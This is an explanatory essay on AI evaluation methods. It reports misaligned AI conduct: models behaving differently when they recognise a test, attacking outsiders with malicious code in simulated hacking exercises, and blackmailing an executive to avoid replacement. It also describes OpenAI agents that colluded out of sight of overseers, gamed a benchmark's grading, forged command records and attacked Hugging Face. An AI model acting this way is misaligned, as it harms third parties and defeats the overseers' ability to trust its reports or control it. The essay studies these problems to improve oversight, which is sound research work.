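To find out whether the July run was an anomaly, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which an agent might attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. The figure was 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8 per cent for Opus 4.8, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 per cent for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1, which replaced Mythos 5, did so in 0.3 per cent of runs, or one in 300, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

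A low figure can have more than one cause. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, the main reason in its chain of thought was a practical obstacle, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But the newer Anthropic models also stated much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as people intend). The Institute therefore couldn't tell whether they had improved or had become better at spotting such tests.

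Anthropic's newer models also did better in its replays, beginning the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the two organisations as disagreeing about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. The Institute, however, says only that it can't separate the two explanations. Both fit the low rates, but they lead to different predictions about how a new model would behave in the same situation if it didn't recognise it as a test.

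A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises, or states, that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish this from recognising that the surroundings are simulated, because the two can distort a result in opposite directions. A model that thinks its targets are made up may attack them more readily than it would attack real ones, so the test overstates the danger. If it thinks the testers want to see whether it attacks, it may hold back, and the test understates the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, which makes its 32 per cent attack rate hard to interpret, although the attacks were still outside its instructions.

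### Clever Hans

Long before there were computers, testers had trouble with subjects that responded to them. In Berlin in the early 1900s, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf examined Hans in 1904 and found no trickery. Von Osten was honest, and Hans could answer other people's questions when von Osten was away.

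Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. Hans did well only when the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see them. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward very slightly after asking a question and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, without realising it. He later played the horse, tapping while other people thought of numbers, and could often stop in the right place.

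The commission had watched the horse carefully and recorded its taps correctly. But it had treated the horse alone as the system, when only the horse and the questioner together could do arithmetic. Pfungst showed this by changing the observer and keeping the horse the same, which is still the best way to find out what an observer contributes.

An AI system can recognise a test from similar clues, such as a company with an implausible name or a tempting secret in the first email. The testers' own equipment can also reveal the test. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that the Institute placed in a sealed-off test environment in April 2026. Despite precautions, the agent identified the Institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the Institute's research.

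Pfungst removed the cue by using a questioner who didn't know the answer. Cues are harder to remove when testing a language model, because the model's only input is text and the test is part of that text. Researchers have instead tried to change what the model infers about its situation.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 the chance to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it, and asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers grouped the runs by the model's own conclusion, so something else about the runs might have affected both that conclusion and its choice.

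Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) dealt with that objection in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by editing the models' reasoning. Models acted covertly less often when the edited reasoning mentioned a test than when it didn't. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that suppressing internal activity patterns associated with recognising a test made unwanted behaviour somewhat more common. Doing the same to Opus 5.5 in the Institute's 100 exercises would be a fair test of the two explanations for its good record. The main risk is that the suppression would also impair something else, such as the model's caution.

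### Correcting the figure

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the runs it recognises as tests and in 20 per cent of all other runs, and that it recognises half of all tests. In 1,000 test runs, it will misbehave in 10 of the 500 it recognises and 100 of the 500 it doesn't, so the tester will report a rate of 11 per cent. In ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate will be 20 per cent.

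In general, if a is the share of tests that the model recognises, r its rate of misbehaviour in those and u its rate in the others, the test shows

T = a·r + (1 − a)·u, so u = (T − a·r) / (1 − a).

With the figures above, (0.11 − 0.5 × 0.02) / 0.5 gives 0.20 again. To do this calculation, a tester needs to know not only T but also how many runs the model recognised and how it behaved in them.

He also needs to know how often the model mistakes real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports statements about being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic. If the imaginary model made that mistake equally often, and then behaved as it does in tests, its rate in use would be 19.9 per cent instead of 20. This correction is small, but it would grow if models became more likely to take any task for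 a test.

A larger problem is that the unrecognised tests may not resemble ordinary use. A model is more likely to recognise a crude test with an obvious temptation than a subtle one. The runs in which it doesn't recognise the test may therefore contain milder temptations, and their rate could underestimate the rate in situations where the temptation is strong and real. A formula can't correct for this, so the tester has to compare the scenarios with what people actually ask the model to do.

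Testers also cannot observe recognition directly. They usually count the runs in which the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose the imaginary model mentions the test in only 100 of the 500 runs in which it recognises one, and misbehaves in 2 of those 100. A tester who discards them is left with 108 cases of misbehaviour in 900 runs, or 12 per cent. He will think he has corrected the figure, but he has raised it by only one of the nine percentage points needed.

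Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 per cent of the Institute's simulated runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45 per cent. The question may have revealed a suspicion the model already had, or it may have prompted one.

The choice between these measures makes a large difference to what can be concluded from the model's 60 per cent attack rate, assuming that the figures come from the same runs and that recognising a test never makes the model attack more. If it recognised 2 per cent of runs as tests, its attack rate in the others was at most about 61 per cent. If it recognised 45 per cent, the rate in the others could have been anything from 60 to 100 per cent. Even at 100 per cent, the attacks in unrecognised runs would make up only 55 per cent of all runs, so the model must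 also have attacked in at least a ninth of the runs it recognised.

Opus 5.5 never attacked in 300 runs, so there is less to analyse. If it recognised none of the runs as tests, its true attack rate is probably below 1 per cent. If it recognised nine in ten, only 30 runs show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and those are compatible with an attack rate of nearly 10 per cent. If it recognised them all, the runs are evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

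A model can also mislabel a real situation as a test. Mythos 5 did so in July, and the replays suggest that the label was more an excuse for its actions than their cause, since clarifying the facts changed its answers much more than its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has called its surroundings simulated. Discarding every such run would have excluded the one in which a real maintainer had to refuse the code.

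## Scoring a model's values: the wording of questions and the agreement of graders

Researchers can't count a model's values the way they could count attacks in the Institute's exercises, so many give models questionnaires written for people and treat the answers as evidence of the models' values. In her University of Sydney doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson (2026) argued that such tests partly create what they measure.

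Johnson draws on second-order cybernetics, which she illustrates with a thermostat. An engineer can check whether a room has reached the set temperature, but can also ask why somebody chose that setting and who decides what counts as comfortable. Similarly, developers can check whether a model's answers earn high marks in training, but Johnson wants them to also ask who gave the marks, on what instructions, and whose values made those instructions seem natural. She wants the same questions put to the people who write the tests.

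### From a survey question to a place on a map

Johnson developed her own test, the World Values Benchmark, during an internship at Google in 2022. She based it on the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have questioned people in more than a hundred countries since 1981 about religion, family, politics and morals. She tried it on two of Google's language models of the time, LaMDA and PaLM. Her method has four steps:

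1. Turn each survey question into 6 to 20 differently worded prompts, with a fixed list of answers such as "very important" and "not at all important".
2. For each prompt, obtain the model's probability for every answer on the list, scale these to add up to 100 per cent, and average them over the prompts.
3. Correct for any answers that the model favours whatever the question.
4. Compare the result with the answers people gave in different countries.

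Recording the probability of each answer preserves the less likely ones. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent, a researcher who records only the most likely answer will write down "yes" every time.

Johnson compares models with countries in two ways. One is to add up the differences. Of the Australians in the survey, 92 per cent said that family was very important in their lives, and PaLM gave that answer 84 per cent, which adds 8 points to the distance between them. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

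D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the share of people who gave answer x and Q(x) is the model's probability for it. This penalises a model heavily for almost ruling out an answer that a fair number of people give. PaLM gave only 0.5 per cent to the answer that abortion is always justifiable, which 12 per cent of French respondents chose. That answer adds 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.005), or about 0.38, to the divergence from France. "Very important" adds only about 0.08 to the divergence from Australia on the family question, although the gaps in percentage points (11.5 and 8) are fairly similar.

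The correction in the third step can reverse a result. Suppose a model gives "important" 70 per cent and "unimportant" 30 per cent on a question, but favours "important" by 80 to 20 even when the prompt has no particular subject. Dividing the first figures by the second gives 0.875 and 1.5, which scale to 37 and 63 per cent, so the model is now scored as finding the subject unimportant. This is reasonable for a researcher who, like Johnson, wants to know what difference the question made, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the model will tell its users.

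Johnson describes the correction in two ways that aren't equivalent. In one passage she divides by the model's habitual preferences, as in this example. In another she also replaces those preferences with ones derived from the human survey answers, which would make the model's results more like people's before she compared the two.

She then placed PaLM on a map that the survey's organisers use to compare countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression, and ten survey items determine each country's position. She calculated positions for two versions of PaLM, with 62 billion and 540 billion internal settings:

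| Method | Secular (62B) | Self-expression (62B) | Secular (540B) | Self-expression (540B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Sets of prompts | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Sets of prompts, corrected | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Changing the method moved the smaller model about 0.53 units across the map. When Johnson used the same method for both models, they were never more than 0.09 units apart. Comparing one model's single-prompt position with the other's corrected position would therefore mostly measure the change of method.

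The corrected positions lie near Spain and Luxembourg, although PaLM's answers on abortion and belief in hell were closest to those of Americans. Both results can be right because each position on the map combines ten items, so two positions can be close even when the answers to one item differ greatly.

After the correction, the two versions have almost the same coordinates, which could have happened in two ways. Johnson may have removed some noise and found that two models with similar training give similar answers. Or she may have mixed in the human answers, which alone would have brought the models closer together.

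Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that method had an even larger effect in four small models. He measured the average squared difference between a model's answers and people's. By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. Mistral's model was 0.022 from the United States when it reasoned before answering and chose its words partly at random, but 0.188 when it always chose the most likely next word. A researcher could therefore report that the model was about as close to Americans as some other Western country is, or that it was further from them than Germans are from Iranians.

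### "How unimportant is family in your life?"

Johnson averaged over many wordings because of replies like those she got from LaMDA in May 2022. When she asked how important family was in its life, LaMDA called its family "super important". When she asked how important or not important family was, it said its friends mattered more. When she asked how unimportant family was, it said it was close to its siblings and its father but not to its mother. LaMDA had no family, so these replies can't have been reports of anything.

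Johnson considers the three questions nearly equivalent, and says that people would attend to the word "family" where the model attended to "unimportant". But "How unimportant is family in your life?" is a strange question, and a person might well wonder what had prompted it. She shows one reply to that wording and two to each of the others. The two replies to the same wording agree in both cases, which suggests that the wording made the difference, though five replies are little evidence.

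Some of her prompts would confuse people too. One is "Would you not like to have homosexuals as neighbours?", with yes and no as the allowed answers. "No" could mean that the speaker wouldn't like such neighbours or wouldn't mind them. In the original survey, people instead pick from a list the groups they wouldn't want as neighbours. PaLM's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands, but this may partly reflect how it interpreted the question.

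People's answers also depend on wording, which is why survey designers test their questions. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared models with people and found that models also reacted to changes that had little effect on people's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from an American census survey. The models favoured answers with certain labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers shuffled the answers to cancel out this bias, the models' choices were close to random.

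More recent models are less erratic, but the wording still matters. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) asked four families of models questions about facts and values, with the random choice of words turned off. For each question, they calculated the share of prompts that produced the most common answer. This share averaged 0.85 for facts and 0.79 for values. Replacing words with near-synonyms hardly changed the answers, with shares of 0.94 for facts and 0.93 for values, but changing the order of the answer options reduced the shares to 0.49 and 0.33. A model that always picked the first of four options would score 0.25 as the options rotated.

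The figures for the effect of answer order should be read with some caution. If "agree" moves from A to C, a model that still agrees will answer C, so researchers have to match answers by content rather than by letter. Kamal and colleagues describe tracking the correct answer during a shuffle, but a question about values has no correct answer.

Models' choices in concrete situations seem to vary less with wording than their answers to questionnaires. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3 per cent across five versions of the prompt, while decisions in described situations varied by 2.5 per cent. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on situations in which they had to choose whether to protect a living being or an object first. Another model reworded the situations, and 262 rewordings that passed checks on their meaning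 produced no statistically reliable change in the four models' choices. Those checks would presumably have excluded questions such as "How unimportant is family?"

The task around a question can affect a model's answer more than the question's wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices to make while writing a news article, a post for the forum Reddit, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. In one experiment, the models chose between countries on questions such as which had "better vibes". The choices of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B showed a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons between tasks, 10 per cent of those between paraphrases and 5 per cent of those between levels of randomness. The last figure is about what chance alone would produce.

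In a second experiment, the models chose between outcomes such as gaining money, saving lives and avoiding shutdown. The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed from one task to another. But when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three conditions. A tester who used only the school essay might have published an alarming result that a tester using only the news article would have missed.

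### Do evaluators create the values they measure?

Johnson explains her claim by analogy with quantum physics. In certain experiments on pairs of particles, physicists can't explain the results by assuming that each particle already had a fixed result for every measurement they might have made. This follows from John Bell's theorem, provided that the particles don't influence each other at a distance. Johnson argues that a language model likewise has no fixed answers before it is prompted, and that the prompt helps create the answer. She says she doesn't think language models are quantum systems.

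A language model can have a fixed list of answers, one for each wording of a question, which is the kind of list that Bell's theorem rules out for entangled particles. If the model answers without random choices, researchers can put each wording to a fresh copy and record all the answers. Johnson points out that some systems still vary from run to run with the randomness turned off. For those systems, researchers can repeat each prompt and record how often each answer occurs.

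Ashby's observer chose which of the pendulum's variables to record, and an evaluator likewise chooses how to word the questions. But the evaluator doesn't choose the model's answers or how likely each one is, so the spread of answers over a set of wordings could be a stable fact about the model. Evaluators would then be wrong to report one part of the spread as the model's opinion, and they could correct this by reporting the rest.

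An average over wordings isn't enough, though. Suppose two models are asked the same question in ten wordings. One answers "yes" half the time to each wording, while the other always answers "yes" to five of the wordings and never to the other five. Johnson's benchmark would give both models 50 per cent, although anyone who knows the wording can perfectly predict the second model's answer.

Some models do behave like the second. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models ranked genes from the same data under different prompts. Each prompt could give nearly the same list on every run, but two prompts with similar meanings gave different lists. The five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested also all shifted towards poorer countries when writing a video script, and towards richer ones when they had no task. If each test created its own result, it would be hard to explain why five models from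 different companies moved in the same direction.

The amount of spread also seems to be characteristic of a model. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what models would pay for things like a hotel room with a view. Across several rewordings, the estimates stayed close together for Gemini 3.1 Pro but varied widely for Llama 3.3 70B, and some of Llama's were negative. *The Generation Gap* (2024) found that eight prompts produced inconsistent answers to 56.3 per cent of questions from the World Values Survey. Yet on 95.5 per cent of questions, more than half of the answers fell on a single option or the ones next to it. A more direct test would measure the spread with half of the wordings and check how well it predicts the spread with the other half.

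The evaluator must still decide which prompts count as asking the same question. Nothing inside a model determines whether a question in a school essay is the same as that question asked on its own. Trhlik and colleagues found that having no task was one of the more unusual conditions, so evaluators can't treat it as a neutral baseline. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) similarly concludes that the goals researchers infer from a model's choices hold only for the contexts and prompts used. The spread is therefore a fact only relative to a stated set of prompts.

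A stable spread of answers may also have little to do with values, since a model that always picks answer A is very stable. Libovický suggests looking at how answers to different questions correlate. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society are also more likely to hold certain views about mothers and work. The Mistral model that came closest to the American averages had a pattern of correlations unlike that of any country he examined, so its answers matched Americans' on individual questions but not as a set of opinions.

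Johnson's claim is more convincing when applied to what happens after a test. If a company publishes a score and trains its next model to improve it, the test has helped to create the values that the next test measures. This is ordinary cause and effect, and researchers can study it if they keep records of the earlier model. They can't always retest that model, because the versions of LaMDA and PaLM that Johnson tested are no longer in service.

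### Eighty-six agreements out of a hundred

Researchers can score multiple-choice answers automatically, but a grader has to read a longer transcript and decide, for example, whether the model deceived the user. Evaluators often use two or more graders and report how much they agree.

Suppose two graders each read the same 100 transcripts and each flag 10 as deceptive:

| | Second grader flags | Second grader doesn't flag |
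|---|---|---|
| First grader flags | 3 | 7 |
| First grader doesn't flag | 7 | 83 |

They agree on 86 transcripts, which sounds good. But two graders who flagged a tenth of the transcripts at random would both flag about 1 in 100 and both pass about 81, so they would agree on about 82. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much better than chance the graders did, as a share of how much better they could have done:

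κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale, which *LAMUS* (2026) reproduces, 0.22 counts as "fair" and anything above 0.80 as "almost perfect". "Fair" seems generous here, since both graders flagged only 3 of the 17 transcripts that at least one of them flagged.

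Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is. If the graders had each flagged 50 of the 100 transcripts and agreed on 86, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.72. Serious misbehaviour is usually rare in tests, so graders who seldom flag anything will agree on most transcripts even if they flag different ones. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models graded the same medical answers. On one criterion they nearly always agreed because all three almost always marked "no", but they didn't agree on which answers to mark "yes". Their average kappa over all the criteria was 0.118.

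A low kappa can also exaggerate a disagreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a grader whose marks correlate closely with other people's (0.95) but are consistently 0.3 points lower. Kappa could then be only 0.45, even though adding 0.3 to the grader's marks would remove much of the difference.

### People and models as graders

Model graders are cheap and fast, so evaluators increasingly use them and check a sample of their work against people's. Four papers from 2026 give some idea of how well this works. In *NormasTCU* (2026), graders judged whether texts in Brazilian Portuguese were relevant to a search. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used models to grade other models' scientific work and compared them with five experts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) was about undesirable behaviour by AI models, and *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated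 Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) was about the safety of replies to users with signs of psychosis. They report these kappas:

| Subject | Between people | Between models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of texts | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.91 | mostly 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Scientific work | 0.62 to 0.91 | not reported | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Undesirable behaviour | within 0.05 of 0.71 | not reported | 0.71 |
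| Replies to psychosis | not reported | 0.51 to 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.75 |

In the second and third rows, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the first row, models agreed with each other more than with people, partly because they were more likely than people to call a text relevant. The 0.91 compares GPT-5-mini's answers to one prompt with its own answers to another, rather than two models' answers.

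The psychosis researchers also combined three models into a jury that decided by majority vote. The jury's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, while its best member, a Gemini model, scored 0.75 alone. But *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, mentions a panel of three models whose agreement with people reached 0.90 on items about lung cancer care. Adding graders may not help if the extra ones are worse or make the same mistakes.

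Averages also hide large differences between criteria. The psychosis jury's kappa was 0.97 for whether a reply had failed to refer the user to help, but 0.34 for whether it embellished. Graders can presumably find a referral by looking for it, but they have to judge what counts as embellishment. Scoring a model's values is probably more like judging embellishment, and none of the four papers tested graders on anything as contested as religion or abortion.

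### What written principles leave open

Evaluators give graders written principles to try to make their judgements more uniform. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that such principles often don't determine a verdict. The paper draws on work by Buyl and colleagues about the comparisons companies use in training, where a person or a model reads two replies and marks the better one. Buyl and colleagues sort these comparisons into three groups. In *consensus*, every relevant principle favours the same reply. In *conflict*, at least two principles favour different replies. In *indifference*, no principle clearly favours either.

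Suppose a grader must choose between two replies using the principles "be helpful" and "avoid harm". The user has asked how much alcohol is safe with a common painkiller. One reply gives a figure and a warning, and the other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The first is more helpful, but the second may do more to avoid harm. If two replies differ only in whether they open with "Hello", neither principle helps the grader, who must still choose one.

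Razeghi reports that in a large portion of the data that Buyl and colleagues studied, the principles conflicted or gave no reason to prefer either reply. Annotators sometimes went against the principles even when the principles agreed with one another, and the principle that usually won a conflict varied between datasets and between annotators. The final record typically shows only which reply won, not whether the grader put helpfulness first, put caution first or misread the question.

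A grader who rejects an answer that all the principles support has made a mistake by the stated standard. If the principles conflict, the standard doesn't determine a right answer until someone adds a rule about which principle takes priority. Two graders who always agree in these conflicts are probably following the same unwritten rule, but a high kappa doesn't identify that rule. Evaluators could report kappa separately for cases where the principles agree and cases where they conflict, which would at least show how much of the graders' agreement the written principles can explain.

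### Halve it and add 1

When graders agree, their grading procedure is objective in the laboratory sense, and roughly in the sense that Maturana's community of standard observers is objective. But their agreement is evidence for a verdict only if they would probably have disagreed had the verdict been wrong.

Von Foerster had a mathematical model of how observers can arrive at stable results. Take any number, halve it, add 1, and do the same to the answer. Starting from 10, this gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, getting ever closer to 2. Starting from −6 gives −2, 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which also approaches 2. If x is one number and x′ the next, then

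x′ − 2 = (x − 2) / 2,

so each step halves the distance from 2 and the starting number eventually makes no difference. Von Foerster called such stable values *eigenvalues*, a term from mathematics. He suggested that the objects people perceive are stable in a similar way. A child who repeatedly grasps, drops and looks at a ball settles into a pattern of handling it, and "ball" is a name for that pattern.

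Different procedures can produce the same result. If you repeatedly add 2 to a number and take the square root, you approach 2. Starting from 7, for example, you get 3, 2.24 and 2.06. Other procedures also lead to 2, so someone who sees only the final number can't tell which one produced it. Similarly, several graders may reach the same verdict because they all understood the transcript, or because they all prefer long and confident answers. Models that learned from much of the same text could easily share such a preference. The models in *NormasTCU* shared a bias towards calling texts relevant, and an evaluator who looked only at their agreement would have missed it.

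In von Foerster's example, the operation alone determines the outcome. If the observer adds a reading r from an instrument instead of adding 1, repeatedly halving and adding r leads to 2r, because half of 2r plus r is 2r. The starting number still makes no difference, but the outcome now depends on what the instrument measures. An observer can test this by changing what is measured. If the reading rises from 1 to 3, the stable value should move from 2 to 6.

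Evaluators can test graders in the same way, by altering a transcript so that the right verdict changes and checking whether the graders change theirs. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports a similar test. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. Judged by the first figure alone, the model would have seemed better at spotting errors than it was.

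### Longino's conditions

The test with altered transcripts works only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. The philosopher Helen Longino was concerned with the assumptions that nobody in a group notices because everyone shares them. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and that people with different assumptions are the likeliest to expose them. She therefore treated objectivity as something that communities achieve, to a greater or lesser degree, through criticism. In the version she gave in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), a community needs:

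1. public places for criticism, such as journals and conferences;
2. a willingness to change its views in response to criticism;
3. publicly recognised standards for judging theories and criticisms;
4. "tempered" equality of intellectual authority, so that nobody's view wins through power or status alone, although expertise still counts.

A jury of models that vote separately meets hardly any of these conditions. Its members don't see each other's reasons, and the majority vote discards the minority's verdict. To provide a place for criticism, evaluators would have to publish the transcripts along with each grader's verdict and reasons, including those of the outvoted graders.

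They would also have to publish the grading instructions and any rule about which principle takes priority. Razeghi recommends recording why a grader let one principle override another, much as judges explain their decisions. A critic could then object to the reason as well as the result.

The condition about responding to criticism is harder for models to meet. A model grader may change its verdict when someone objects, but this means little if bad objections change it as readily as good ones. Evaluators could test for this by giving it both kinds. If critics show that a whole panel of models marks down short replies, the people who run the panel usually have to rewrite the instructions and have the transcripts graded again.

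Equality of authority requires members whose views can differ. Two prompts for GPT-5-mini don't make two independent graders, and models from three companies may still share assumptions. A panel grading replies to psychosis would probably need clinicians and people who have had psychosis, and its organisers would have to take their objections seriously even when the models outvoted them. Johnson similarly wants companies to show their models' results on her benchmark to policymakers, social scientists and affected communities, who could then help decide whether a model needs changing for a particular use.

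A community can meet all of Longino's conditions and still be wrong, because the critic who would have noticed the mistake may not exist yet. Its members may also fail to agree. After hearing every argument about the alcohol and the painkiller, some graders will still prefer the reply with the figure, and others will prefer the one that mentions the pharmacist. The panel could then publish two scores, one for each order of priority. A company building a general assistant might use one score and a hospital the other.

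## METR's outside reviews: what access and independence change

An evaluator that publishes every grader's verdict and reasons may still have chosen which transcripts the graders read. When the evaluator is also the company selling the model, people tend to ask for an independent review. The non-profit evaluation group METR published several in the second half of 2026. One examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In another, METR investigated why more than a thousand OpenAI agents had cooperated without permission, and why over half of them had attacked another company.

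### Agreeing with Anthropic for a different reason

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Three of its eight main claims are that the models probably have no strong abilities hidden from testers, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does would be very unlikely to have escaped notice. The report also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, such as underestimating how often its models recognise tests. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, and Claude is the family of models being assessed.

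Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public version. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and its comments led to minor changes to the review that did not affect the conclusions.

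METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But it thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's training or precautions. It called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's conclusion therefore offers little reassurance about more capable models.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the odds are nine to one in favour of low risk. A finding of low risk should multiply those odds by

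P(finding of "low" | risk is low) / P(finding of "low" | risk is high).

If the methods always give "low" when the risk is low, and detect a high risk nine times in ten, the ratio is 1/0.1 and the odds that the risk is low rise from 9:1 to 90:1. If they detect a high risk only one time in five, the ratio is 1/0.8 and the odds rise to about 11:1. In that case, even seeing every result Anthropic's methods had ever produced would give the reader little more reason for confidence.

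Examples that Anthropic kept from the public made its case look weaker, because they led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was less effective than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would have been too reassured about the monitoring, even if he reasoned well. He and METR could settle such a disagreement by comparing documents, but only if Anthropic let them.

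### Six days with OpenAI's records

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and began cheating on the benchmark together. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

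For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't question the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

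Relying largely on the reasons that agents gave in their chains of thought, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark marked their work, so that they could fool it. The Decoder, reporting OpenAI's July account, wrote instead that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that learning how the scoring worked was the most common reason for joining the attack. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computers that the group could share.

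Another reason to accept this conclusion is that the agents had little to gain from a stolen answer key. Days before the attack, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not simply submit those answers, because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark included no such check. An observer who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have found the attack very hard to explain.

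Wijk and colleagues write only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by this. Agents' stated reasons can differ from what drives them, though these agents may have been fairly candid, because they apparently thought nobody would score their reasoning. They took more interest in how their actions would look than in how their reasoning would. At least a fifth of the transcripts show agents interested in tampering with the record, and 96 of them, about 7 per cent, contain a false record of a command or its result. All the forgeries the investigators found were small and obvious tests. A really good forgery might leave no trace, but the investigators argue that agents capable of one would probably have left some half-good ones along the way.

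The investigators couldn't test their explanation by replaying the incident with changes, as researchers later did for the UK AI Security Institute's incident. Somebody with access to the model could tell an agent in advance exactly how its work would be marked. If the agent still tried to break into Hugging Face for clues about the marking, that would cast serious doubt on METR's account. If it no longer tried, that would be better evidence of its motive than anything it wrote in July.

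### One model reading another's transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of words and word fragments long, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to take much of it on trust.

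The analysis agents made some mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to some of Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents had approved the change.

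GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to judge its own conduct. They found no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. But they thought a similar investigation without AI help would have taken much longer than the time they had.

### How OpenAI's account compares

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to a research prototype that the company never meant to release, and METR agrees. The word "primarily" allows for a lesser role for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

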